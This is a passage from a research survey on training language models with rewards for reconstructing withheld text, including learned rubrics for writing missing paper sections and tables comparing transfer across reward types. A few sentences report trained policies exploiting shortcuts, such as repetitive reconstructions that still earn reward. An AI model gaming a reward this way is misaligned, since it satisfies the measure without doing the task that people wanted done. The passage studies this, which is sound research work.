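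The drawback is that the policy never has to come up with a candidate sentence, decide how much it should cover, or recognise that a vague statement like C would be useless to a reader. It also practises avoiding only the errors that GPT-5 included. And it may find shortcuts. When there were just three options, Lu and colleagues saw their model look for flaws in the alternatives without working out what was missing. Reordering also allows shortcuts, such as using a character's name as a clue or placing a pronoun after its noun.

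None of these three studies tested writing. The closest test was IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions. Adding masked passages to the training raised the IFEval score by 0.2 points compared with more of the old training.

Training a model to write the passage doesn't guarantee better prose either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with activations, four rounds of training on judged answers and matching names raised one inverter's gist score from 0.35 to 0.63. But the share of its reconstructions in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%. The reward hardly discouraged repetition because a question-answering model can extract facts from repetitive text, but a person asking for a summary would object to it.

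### Writing a paper's missing section

The most direct evidence on open-ended writing comes from Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026). In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length.

The first test was whether language models could tell good sections from bad. When a judge compared a model's section with the human original, it chose the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models involved. When the sections were scored with a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for that paper, the model's section scored higher every time. The rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they favoured sections that summarised the whole paper. Human authors deliberately leave most of that out, so a judge that only checks coverage would penalise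 them.

The group's solution was to learn the rubric from the human originals. The steps are:

1. A language model reads a paper with a section missing and writes a rubric for that section, following a general set of instructions.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the human original and a model's attempt.
3. Another model sees where the human scored lower and revises the instructions to widen the gap in the human's favour.
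4. After several revisions, the group trains the policy with GRPO on the resulting rubrics.
5. They then repeat the process, looking for whatever faults the trained policy still has.

Instructions learned from only eight papers shifted the average gap on five other papers from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.8 points in the human's. The new rubrics rewarded focus, economy and careful selection.

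This departs from all four families of score. In the main experiments, neither the rubric writer nor the judge sees the withheld section of the paper in question. Human originals shape the general instructions, and the reward measures whether an attempt is good by those standards. An attempt can therefore reach a different conclusion from the authors without losing reward, provided it suits the paper, but the policy isn't directly learning to work out what the authors wrote.

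The group trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, using the first two sets of rubrics. They kept the third set for testing and switched to GPT-5.6 as the judge. A score of 10 means parity with the human originals.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
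| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

On the third set, the trained model gained 1.2 points and tied with a much stronger model. This is a fairly demanding test, because the group had learned that set by searching for the trained model's remaining faults. The second set is less convincing as a measure of quality, since even the untrained model scores above the human authors on it.

The study's authors then compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the authors' own papers, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's section 16 times and the untrained model's twice, mostly because the untrained model crammed in too much. They knew their papers well, but they had also designed the method and knew what sort of writing it encouraged. The result shows a real improvement over a weak starting point but little more, because the study has no SFT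 version and the authors didn't compare the trained model's sections with the originals.

The same approach worked on stories, where a single round of training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2 and the authors preferred the trained model 19 to 1. Wikipedia sections improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame a weak training judge. The task may also be responsible, because the policy received only a title and a heading, and better judgement about what to include doesn't supply facts that the model never learned.

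Even the learned rubrics did not capture some features of style. In the story experiment, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a small program that measured surface form, rewarding human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation, brought the average down to 20, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

All of this work is open-ended, but the policy was tested on the kind of writing it had practised, as were the policies in the VR-CLI experiments on novel chapters and the PrefBERT experiments on open-ended questions. There is still very little evidence that reconstructing one kind of text makes a model better at writing another.

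### Comparing transfer across the scores

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of rewards is the closest to a fair one. Besides their open-ended benchmarks, they tested general knowledge, school science, mathematics and programming. The table gives averages over those four.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 68.0 | 75.8 |
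| GRPO, RLPR | 68.1 | 75.7 |
| GRPO, model checking criteria | 67.2 | 76.3 |
| SFT | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| GRPO, keywords and style (RLVRR) | 70.0 | 78.2 |

BLEU, likelihood and the model judge transferred about equally well, and all did worse than SFT. Most of the improvement on the larger model came from the school science test. On the other three tests, no method changed the score by more than about 2.3 points. The references were answers from GPT-4o-mini, and the judge checked criteria without comparing meanings, so the results may not hold for passages withheld from documents.

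*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that a Llama model trained with a reward model scored roughly 13 points higher on chat and creative writing than the BLEU-trained version from Chang and colleagues. The two started from the same base model but came from separate projects, so the reward is only one possible reason for the gap.

The next table lists the best evidence for each score. The rows differ in their models, training data, tests and comparison methods, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows.

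| Reward and method | Policy and training data | Test | Before | After | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, SWE-RL | Llama 3.3 70B, software patches | Predicting program output | 61.9 | 75.5 | SFT, 75.1 |
| Embedding similarity, Tibetan study | Qwen3-4B, translation | Headline similarity after 1,000 examples | – | 0.569 | SFT, 0.546 |
| Likelihood of one token, RLP | Qwen3 1.7B, documents | Mathematics and science | 30.3 | 36.0 | Ordinary training, 30.9 |
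| Likelihood of an answer, RLPR | Qwen2.5 7B, general questions | Seven reasoning tests | 40.9 | 53.6 | Trained verifier, 52.0 |
| Yes/no judge, RLPT | Qwen3-4B, mostly web text | MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 | None |
| Judge's 1–10 rating, GIANTS | Qwen3-4B, language papers | Same task, eight fields | 4.75 | 5.97 | SFT with reasoning, 5.05 |
| Exact next token, RPT | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, mathematics | MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 71.1 | None on this test |
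| Multiple choice, Golden Goose | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, masked passages and standard problems | GPQA Diamond | 64.4 | 66.8 | Standard problems only, 62.9 |
| Paragraph order | Llama 3.1 8B, long documents | RULER | 58.8 | 67.1 | None on the full test |
| Rubric learned from originals | Qwen3.5-27B, paper sections | Authors' preference | – | 16 of 18 | Untrained model, 2 of 18 |

The rival column matters most. RLP and GIANTS clearly beat ordinary training on the same kind of text. SWE-RL barely beats SFT, the embedding reward has a small lead, but on its own measure, and RLPT has no rival listed.

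No published study appears to train one policy on the same withheld texts with all four scores. Jiang and colleagues leave out embeddings. Zhao and colleagues leave out likelihood rewards, as does the work on detecting training data.
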